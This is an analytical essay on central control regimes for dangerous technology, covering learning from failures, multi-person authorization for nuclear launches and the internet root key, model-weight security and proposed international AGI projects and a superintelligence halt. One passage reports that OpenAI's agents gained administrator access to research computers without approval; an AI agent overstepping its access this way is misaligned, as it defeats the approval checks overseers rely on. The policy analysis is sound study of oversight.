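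Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better when people understand a danger well and can predict it. His argument also depends on errors staying small. The philosopher Robert Goodin had objected, with nuclear power in mind, that trial and error is acceptable only if there is good reason to expect small errors, since otherwise the harm may outweigh the value of the lessons. Wildavsky answered that people should make many small trials, so that mistakes show up while the harm they do is still small.

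That is good advice for hospitals choosing email filters, because one hospital can try a new filter while the others watch. It does not help with a model that one thief could use to harm everyone, because the first error may be the largest. A capability jump also leaves little time between the first small failures and the large ones.

### Lessons that frequent failures do not teach

Small errors mostly teach people about errors of the same kind. Airlines had long experience of hijackings before 2001. Most hijackers had wanted money, publicity or a flight to another country, so airlines trained crews to cooperate and land the aircraft safely. On 11 September 2001, men who wanted to use airliners as weapons exploited that training. More hijackings of the usual kind would only have made airlines more confident in the training.

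Passengers on the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September 2001 learned by telephone what had happened to the others, and fought back. Distributed learning can be this fast when information gets through. Airlines then fitted locks and stronger cockpit doors, which kept hijackers out but also helped a Germanwings co-pilot lock out his captain in 2015 and deliberately crash the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

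Attackers learn from failures as well. A report on how intruders entered a network may help the next intruders, whereas a report on a worn aircraft part does not help anyone cause the same fault. Defenders therefore cannot publish as much as aviation investigators do, at least until organisations have repaired the flaw the intruders used.

Aviation now faces more deliberate interference. Reports of spoofing, in which someone broadcasts false satellite navigation signals, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA. One transmitter can mislead every aircraft in range, but backup systems have kept flights safe so far.

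People can also get used to failures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. False alarms can have the same effect. After the alarm of November 1979, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts were not rare, and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

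### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with the same hidden fault in every aircraft. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered this fault and regained control by switching off the motor that adjusts the aircraft's tail. Their written report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor. The next day the same aircraft crashed with another crew, killing 189 people. As at Dulles in 1974, the crew that crashed did not know enough about a problem that an earlier crew had survived.

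After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Within three days, regulators around the world had grounded the fleet. The US kept it grounded for 20 months.

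The industry had decades of practice in learning from accidents, yet two crashes happened in less than five months. Earlier accidents could not have revealed a fault in software that did not yet exist. The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and other countries' regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval, so a mistake in one country's process put passengers at risk in many others.

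The learning system still limited the harm, because investigators quickly connected the two crashes and regulators had the power to stop every MAX from flying. China acted first, two days before the US. By Boeing's count, no other MAX was destroyed through 2025. A distributed defence may have no equivalent of grounding. Hospitals that discover a flaw in their shared software cannot all stop using computers for 20 months, and nobody could order them to.

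### How a central regime could learn without failing

A central regime can study its near misses, and the American warning system had many. From January 1979 to June 1980, its officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. They also held four of the more serious threat assessments. False or misleading data prompted three of these, and a Soviet training launch prompted the other. They never called the final kind of conference, which would have included the president. Such counts show fairly well how often the early checks have to work, but much less about the last check, because it has had so few trials.

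An AI licensing authority could collect reports of near misses from companies and its own staff, but aviation's experience suggests that a separate body should collect them. A company that might lose its licence has a strong reason not to report. Voluntary publication, such as OpenAI's reports on its misbehaving agents, lets the company decide what outsiders learn. Protection from penalties for those who report should have limits, as it does for pilots, so that companies can't use a quick report to excuse deliberate violations.

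Exercises can provide the trials that real life does not. If an authority practises its emergency procedure every week for five years without a failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about 1.2% per exercise, at least for the kinds of emergency it has practised. But staff may behave differently when they know an alarm is an exercise. Exercises that use live equipment are also dangerous, as shown by the alarm of November 1979, which began as a test.

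Red teams, which attack an organisation's defences at its request, can find weaknesses that past incidents have not revealed. In 2015, undercover US government testers got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2001, so this weakness did not show in the record of attacks.

A licensing authority could test itself in the same way by secretly submitting models it knows are dangerous. In the earlier example, three reviewers relied on the developer's test results and together missed one dangerous model in 50. If the authority planted 100 such models, with misleading test results as common as in real applications, there would be an 87% chance that at least one got through. The test would be less informative if the red team thought of the same tricks as the reviewers and missed those a real developer would use.

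A regime can also begin with limited trials, such as licensing one kind of model or running new rules in one country for a year, but some central measures are hard to try in part. For example, Buterin's all-or-nothing authorisation for AI chips rules out testing a shutdown on a few working data centres first. Engineers could practise on a separate batch of chips, or the signatories could agree to stop all the chips for an hour. Neither trial would show how governments and companies would behave six months into a real shutdown.

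## Launch keys, internet root keys and AI model weights: requiring several people to agree

A central control regime can divide its power among several keyholders. Buterin's emergency plan for AI chips, for instance, requires signatures from three international bodies every week. This is a form of *threshold authorization*, a rule that an action needs the consent of at least *k* out of *n* keyholders. The rule is meant to keep any single theft, bribe or mistake from defeating the regime. The systems that control American nuclear weapons and guard the master key to the internet's directory of names have long relied on such rules.

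### How an American launch order works

US nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

The *two-person rule* is meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two people must be present who have passed a screening programme and know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A second barrier is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that stops a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Missile crews also need a launch code from outside their bunker, so two officers who conspired inside it would still lack the code.

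Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, describes how an order reaches the land-based missiles:

1. The president chooses a strike, usually from a prepared list, and proves his identity with a code from a card.
2. A command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.
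3. Each launch crew opens a safe and compares the codes inside with those in the message.
4. At the set time, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough.

The voting rule guards against both treachery and refusal. An unauthorised launch would require the codes and four officers in two crews. If a real order came, the missiles would still launch even if all six officers in the other three crews refused. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of refusing or being unable to act, a crew would vote to launch 81% of the time, and at least two of the five crews would do so more than 99% of the time.

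According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, the president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that giving the president sole authority was partly meant to stop rogue commanders. In the 1950s President Eisenhower worried that nobody would be able to reach him in time, so he gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's security adviser, warned in 1961 that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these permissions, and the last seems to have ended in 1992. Presidents have also lost their own nuclear codes. President Clinton's were reportedly missing for months, and the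 FBI recovered President Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life.

Some reformers want a second person, such as the defence secretary, to have to agree before the president can launch nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle objects that the defence secretary would be a weak check because the president appoints them. She adds that the country might be unable to respond to an attack if the second person were dead, unreachable or opposed. She also doubts that the constitution allows an unelected official to veto the commander-in-chief.

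The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would avoid part of the problem by requiring certificates from the defence secretary and the attorney general unless an enemy is attacking. A president under attack may have less than ten minutes to decide, but one who wants to strike first usually has time to ask. Knight-Boyle replies that officials might argue about whether an attack was under way. That is a real drawback, though the reformers want some argument before a first strike.

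For now, the check on a US president's order to launch nuclear weapons is informal. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, said he would have questioned an unprompted order. Such questions would probably slow a rash president, but this check depends on the habits of whoever takes the call.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system is the directory computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged an entry, and they form a chain that leads up to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps that key. Anyone who stole it could make forged entries look genuine.

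Tamper-resistant devices hold the internet root key. They never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The two sites are in Virginia and California. Slides by Ondřej Filip show that each site has its own seven officers, whose deposit boxes sit in a safe, inside a safe room within a secure ceremony room.

IANA, the part of ICANN that operates the key, needs three of a site's seven officers to activate a device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) says they must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that signs the directory day to day. They usually meet four times a year, and a ceremony runs roughly like this:

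1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA the working keys that it will use in the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes.
2. At least three officers travel to the site and take smartcards from their deposit boxes.
3. They insert the cards into the device one at a time. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from holding the card and not from knowing a secret.
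4. The device uses the root key to sign Verisign's working keys. The officers stay until it is off.

Auditors attend, and ICANN films the whole ceremony and streams it online. The signatures cover only three months, so the officers have to return regularly.

A fault or fire could destroy the devices, so IANA also keeps encrypted backups. Seven other people each hold a share of the key that decrypts them, and any five can rebuild it. In the usual method, with a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one point on the line. A line through any one point could cross the axis at any height, so one person's share reveals nothing about the secret. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. A threshold of five uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

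### The arithmetic of capture and deadlock

Suppose an outsider can corrupt each of *n* keyholders with probability *p*, independently, and an action needs *k* of them. The chance of *capture*, meaning that the outsider controls enough keyholders to act, is the sum over every *i* from *k* to *n* of

C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders from *n*. With five keyholders, three needed and *p* = 5%, exactly three are corrupt with probability 10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 0.113%. Four or five corrupt keyholders add 0.003%, which makes about 0.12% in all. A single keyholder would be corrupt 5% of the time.

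Suppose a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause that corrupts all five keyholders, such as a common employer or government. As with the generators' beta factor, the shared cause sets a minimum, here 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. The remaining 4.5% risk per keyholder adds about 0.09%, so the chance of capture is about 0.6%. That is five times the figure for fully independent keyholders but still far below the 5% for a single keyholder. Requiring a fourth consent would only reduce it to 0.5%.

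The same rule can also block action that should be taken, because if three of the five keyholders are absent or obstructive, the other two cannot act. In general, *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders can cause this *deadlock*, so requiring more consents makes deadlock easier as well as making capture harder. The table assumes that each keyholder has a 5% chance of being corruptible and a 10% chance of being unavailable or unwilling.

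| Consents needed, out of five | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A single keyholder with the same failure rates would be captured 5% of the time and missing 10% of the time. Requiring consent from two, three or four of five keyholders lowers both risks.

The root key's two thresholds suit their jobs. With the same probabilities, three-of-seven signing has a 0.4% chance of capture and a 0.02% chance of deadlock, which makes sense for a task with a deadline every quarter. Five-of-seven recovery has a 0.0006% chance of capture and a 2.6% chance of deadlock, but the higher risk of deadlock is acceptable because IANA should hardly ever need recovery.

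How much a deadlock matters depends on what happens by default. Under Buterin's plan the chips shut down by default, so any one of the three bodies can stop them. If each body accidentally missed one week in 100, the chips would stop about three times every two years.

### The year the officers could not travel

In 2020 the root key came close to deadlock. The trouble began in February, when a safe at the California site would not open the day before a ceremony (Kim Davies, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). ICANN could have moved the ceremony to the Virginia site, but technicians had opened the safe by 15 February, according to Davies's follow-up, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*.

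The pandemic was harder to deal with because it stopped people from reaching either site. Only three of Virginia's seven officers lived in the US, and only two of those could attend on the planned date in April. Without new signatures, computers that check signatures would have started rejecting the directory in July. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that it had deliberately scattered the officers around the world to make collusion harder. Scattering them also raised the risk of deadlock, and the pandemic alone kept nearly all of them at home.

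The board approved a series of fallbacks, and ICANN used the third, a ceremony without the officers present. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the officers sent different members of ICANN's staff the keys to their deposit boxes, and that seven people carried out the ceremony while the officers watched online. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to travel again that year.

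An earlier outline of the plan included drilling open the boxes if necessary. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) objected on an operators' mailing list that using the credentials without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

He had a point, because a threshold rule gives little protection if it is easy to bypass. If one person with a 5% chance of corruption can bypass a three-of-five rule, the chance of capture is back above 5%. ICANN's bypass was much safer, because it needed several employees, the board's approval and a live broadcast. But it showed that ICANN could use the key without the officers in the room. The officers mainly prevent anyone from using the key in secret.

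ICANN can also replace a stolen root key, though a planned replacement is slow. It generated the newest key in April 2024 but did not begin signing with it until 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went to plan, although ICANN was looking into reports of affected systems. Nobody can recall a missile in flight or a stolen copy of an AI model's weights, so launch systems and model weights need stronger protection beforehand.

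### Sagan's problem of redundancy

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied NORAD's false alarms, argued in 2004 that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure, which he called the problem of redundancy. Each extra guard is another possible traitor, like the two bodyguards who murdered Indira Gandhi in 1984. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a team of five has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a team of 20 has an 18% chance.

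Extra guards also share causes of failure, such as their training and commander, and they may leave the work to one another. If a lone inspector misses 10% of problems, two equally careful inspectors should together miss 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, more than the lone inspector. Sagan added that people who feel well protected may take more risks.

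An incident three years later fits his argument. In August 2007, crews at an American air base mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them across the country. Several teams should have checked the missiles for warheads, but none did so properly, and nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

One reply is that Sagan's traitors are people who can do harm alone. An armed guard can shoot the person he is protecting, and an engineer with the right access can copy a file. Adding such people corresponds to the top row of the table, where one corrupt person out of five is enough. A keyholder under a three-of-five rule can do nothing without two others. But the number of consents required has to grow with the number of keyholders. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, going from three-of-five to three-of-ten makes capture about ten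 times more likely.

Shirking has partial remedies too. The two-person rule requires each person to understand the task, which a bystander doesn't have to, and at a root key ceremony everyone follows a published script on camera. Sagan did not oppose all redundancy, but he wanted organisations to weigh these risks before adding guards. The 2007 missile incident suggests that the risks can be large even where the rules are strict.

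### What AI companies have adopted

In 2024, the research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for model weights, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states. Its advice included keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access, as Sagan's argument would suggest. RAND also found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

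Companies have since adopted parts of this. Google DeepMind linked its safeguards to RAND's security levels. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its model weights required approval from several people, and Anthropic said in 2025 that access to its weights required approval from two.

The two employees who approve a request under these rules work for the same company, and its chief executive can dismiss them both. The rules therefore give good protection against a thief or a bribed engineer, but very little against the company's own leaders. They also cover access to weights, and give nobody outside the company a say in whether to begin a large training run.

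Approval rules protect weights only if the equipment enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its research computers without anyone's approval. An intruder who can take over the machine that counts approvals can bypass them, however many are required. Nuclear weapons use separate equipment as well as separate people. Each modern firing system has two different electrical locks that open to different signals, so that a flaw in one should leave the other working. Unlike a second lock, the complete copy of the root key at ICANN's second site gives thieves another place to try, although it protects the key against a fire.

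### Dividing a government project

If governments took over the most advanced AI work, they would have to decide how to divide control of it. Proposals so far concern projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a single AI project under the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid the training of new models. Either the technical staff or the leadership could order an emergency pause, so stopping would take fewer people than continuing. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be assessing their own work.

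Urgent warnings would go to the board and the auditors as well as the project's leaders, which would make it harder for one manager to withhold them. A system like the one US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 could carry these warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Fast warnings matter more when several people have to agree, because they leave more time to reach agreement.

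All these offices would still belong to one government, and a president who could replace their leaders could defeat every check at once.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that several governments should share control of the first AGI project, because the project might gain so much power that it became a world government in practice. If several democracies had real control and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist.

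Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The US could not decrypt the weights alone or stop the other members from decrypting them together.

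Nine governments are more independent of one another than nine employees, but not fully independent. The first five countries on the list already share intelligence, so a spy who got inside their shared systems might need only one more country. Forethought also concedes that having more actors could make the project slower and harder to secure.

Votes would be less evenly divided than the weights. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision and block any major one. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the condition about the founders. Companies may buy up to 23% of the project but may not vote. If they bought the full 23% and those votes lapsed, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%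 of the votes, and under the draft treaty it could take major decisions without allies.

| Arrangement | What several parties must agree to | What one party controls |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Carrying out a launch | Ordering it (the president) |
| Internet root key | Normal use of the key | Suspending the normal procedure (ICANN) |
| AI companies' own rules | Access to weights | Starting a training run (the company's leaders) |
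| A single US project | Training a new model | The institutions that must agree (the US government) |
| Forethought's international project | Decrypting stored weights; major decisions | Ordinary decisions (the US) |

Keyholders who want different things are the least likely to collude but also the most likely to refuse consent, for good reasons or bad. If each of five keyholders has a 30% chance of refusing instead of 10%, a three-of-five rule deadlocks 16% of the time instead of 0.9%. Governments bargaining over AI could easily refuse that often, and one might withhold consent to win a concession on something else.

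Splitting the weights also protects them only while they are in storage. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A US government that seized them while the model was running might not need the other founders' shares. To guard against this, Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If any one leader can shut the system down, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to gain leverage, an unwanted shutdown will happen in about 9% of years. A shutdown would do modest harm if the founders could restart the system within days, but serious harm if hospitals and power grids had come to depend on it.

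## A proposed global halt on superintelligence: would its failure be total and permanent

Forethought's nine governments would share control of a project to build powerful AI, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to stop everyone from building the most powerful kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to do this, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It is probably the most detailed central control regime yet written. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments would halt progress towards it until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. Scher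 and colleagues saw no political will to adopt the treaty when they published the draft.

### How the halt would work

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. New policies would need both countries' consent, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

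The agreement would limit three things:

- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.
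- **Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** Governments would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, lets people train it on scattered computers, or improves AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

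The upper training limit is below the scale of some models already in use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep running such models under supervision, but nobody could train another as large without a special exemption. The limit on chips complements the limits on training, because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

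Countries would enforce the halt with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities. They could use these measures even against countries that had never joined.

### Six ways to fail

The agreement could fail in at least six ways, which differ in how much warning they give, how far they reach and whether governments could recover.

| Failure | Warning | Extent | Can governments undo it? |
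|---|---|---|---|
| Secret violation | Months or years for a small project, days for a large one | One project, unless it succeeds | Yes, until it produces a superintelligence |
| Open withdrawal | 12 months on paper, perhaps none in practice | The whole regime, if the US or China leaves | Yes, until someone builds a superintelligence |
| Slow erosion | Years, but little for a sudden breakthrough | Every limit based on computing power | Partly, by lowering the limits |
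| Leak of models or methods | Perhaps none | Whatever the model or method makes possible | The leak, no; the damage, often |
| Capture by those in charge | Probably months or years | The whole regime | Usually, though perhaps not with advanced AI |
| Wrong verdict | Little or none | From one facility to the whole world | Depends on the verdict |

A government could cheat by hiding chips. Scher and colleagues expect investigators to find a data centre with 100,000 H100s easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that a cluster of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Their assumption about the speed of 16 chips also gives the time that a hidden project would need:

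| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A project small enough to escape notice would therefore need years or decades to go far beyond the limit using 2025 methods, which would give intelligence agencies and whistleblowers time to discover it. The Council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, which weakens formal inspections as a safeguard. Under the current draft, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, so each would depend heavily on its own spies to watch the other.

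Any country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A small country might comply. If the US or China kept its chips, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and resuming the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but these could be triggered by mistake or used for blackmail. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give the world a decade or more to respond to a country that broke away. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would also lose the safe uses of AI.

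A leak is permanent, as with the NSA's stolen tools, and many powerful models were already public before the treaty was drafted. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty could only forbid large amounts of further training on these models. It would also create more for thieves to steal, because developers would have to show the technical body their code and data, and researchers who stumbled on a forbidden method would have to report it. Anyone who stole the archive of those reports would in effect have a collection of ways around the treaty.

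The people in charge could also capture the regime, by exempting their own laboratories or by using chip tracking and interviews with researchers against their opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the risk would be greater without it, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. The mutual veto makes it hard for one government to take over the Council, and the two rivals have good reason to expose each other. The veto gives no protection if both want the same abuse, and other countries could do little to stop them, because the Council can amend the treaty without their consent.

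Inspectors might approve a dangerous training run, or a spy agency might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project. A country with "credible evidence" could attack a suspected site without the Council's prior approval. The Council would review the attack, but since it decides by consensus, the US or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The treaty calls on governments not to retaliate against justified strikes, but a nuclear power bombed by mistake would probably not feel bound by that. In 1979, American officers could check their faulty screens against radar. The treaty's nearest equivalent is a procedure that gives a suspected country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and an attacker that thought the matter urgent could skip it.

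The most consequential verdict would be that the halt could safely end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until a research field has succeeded for years in making AI behave as intended, and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. Methods that work on weaker systems might still fail on a superintelligence, and nobody could test that safely beforehand. Keeping the halt too long would also do permanent harm, because people would die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure, although the exemption for medical research would reduce the number.

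### How a fixed limit wears away

The halt would weaken even if everyone obeyed the limits on training, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore achieve as much as one of

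3<sup>*t*</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations at the start. This *effective training* would be 27 times the original limit after three years and 243 times after five. To keep the halt equally strict, governments would have to lower both the training limit and the size of cluster that people may keep unmonitored:

| Years since the halt began | Effective training that a fixed limit allows | Training limit needed to stay equally strict | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
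|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 |
| 3 | 27 × | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 |
| 5 | 243 × | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.07 |

If the limits stayed fixed, after about four years and two months a training run that nobody had to report would be as powerful as the largest run allowed at the start. If governments lowered the limits instead, they would have to monitor single chips after three years and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be morally undesirable anyway.

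The limits on research exist to prevent this. To keep the drift below a factor of ten over 20 years, methods could improve by no more than about 12% a year, compared with 200% at the estimated trend. That would mean stopping nearly all progress, which would be hard to enforce because people can break the ban with a notebook and a few chips. But the number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical. The ban on large training runs would probably slow progress as well, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale. The technical body could measure any remaining drift by testing the models that people were still allowed to train, and lower the limits to match.

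A sudden advance would be harder to manage. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After another such discovery, 16 chips could do what had previously taken 115, and the technical body might not learn of the discovery until someone used it. An approach to AI other than deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, might need far fewer chips still.

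The draft also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem to help much towards building superintelligence. AI has since taken on a growing share of AI research. If governments adopted the draft now, they would probably need to control how people use existing models as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would be more invasive.

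### Is the halt brittle?

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies which restrict powerful AI to a few holders, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, are brittle. Most of the argument also applies to a halt. Such policies work until weights are stolen, a rival learns to train equally good models, or some other shock arrives, and then there is no backup. They also draw attention away from defences closer to where the harm would occur. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single technical breakthrough that made training cheaper might be enough to defeat these policies, and that the damage will be greater when "the dam eventually breaks" if nobody has invested in other protection.

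They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to make or replace. Scher and colleagues disagree, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. One company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and another, ASML, makes all of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Both sides may be right at different times, because the bottleneck is real while methods stay roughly as they are but weakens with every improvement in efficiency.

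The proposed halt has several layers. Inspectors would watch training, chips and factories, while spies and whistleblowers looked for whatever the inspectors missed. But a single cause could defeat several layers at once, as the tsunami did with the generators at Fukushima. If someone learned to build advanced AI with a few ordinary computers, the limits on training, clusters and chip production would fail together, leaving mainly the research ban and the spies. If the United States and China fell out with each other, every layer could fail.

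The charge that a halt would lead to neglect of other defences is a prediction about politics, since nothing in the draft agreement would stop a hospital from patching its software or a government from screening orders for synthetic DNA. Scher and colleagues also recommend stronger security for AI projects and better plans for responding to incidents. Still, governments have limited money and attention, and officials who believed the halt was working might well put off spending on other defences. Negotiators could reduce this danger by funding those defences in the same agreement.

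How much it matters that a halt led people to neglect other defences depends on the kind of catastrophe that follows if the halt fails. Suppose a catastrophe were certain without a halt, and the halt failed 30% of the time. The halt would do more harm than good on average only if neglected defences made the damage more than 3.3 times as great. That is conceivable for cyberattacks or a new pathogen, where preparation can save many people. But if a superintelligence killed everyone, neglected defences could not have made the damage any greater.

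The two sides disagree mainly about that last possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and expect AI to spread through society over decades. They concede that restricting powerful AI to a few holders would seem appealing, and possibly even necessary, to someone who did expect superintelligence. Scher and colleagues do expect superintelligence, and think some of what it could invent would be impossible to defend against. The criticism that a halt is brittle is therefore a good reason to build other defences alongside it, but little reason for someone who shares MIRI's fears to reject it.

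### Could a halt become permanent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general argument for strong central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people would have done so, and cities might not have survived.

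Bostrom thinks that a general defence against black balls would need policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction, and world governance that can make every state cooperate. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world income. He does not say governments should do this. He warns that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to govern, and that even an unused surveillance system would be a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate.

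The halt would be much narrower than Bostrom's system, because it would monitor only large clusters and a limited group of researchers. But if a few home computers became enough to train a dangerous model, a government determined to keep the halt would have to monitor everyone who owned a home computer. As long as the research limits work, they also protect people's privacy by preventing this.

Surveillance might also make more people want to destroy things. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who would welcome a catastrophe. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is weak evidence of how common such radicalisation is. Ćirković also suggests mapping possible technologies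 in advance to find the dangerous ones, which would at least let governments restrict particular lines of research instead of watching everyone.

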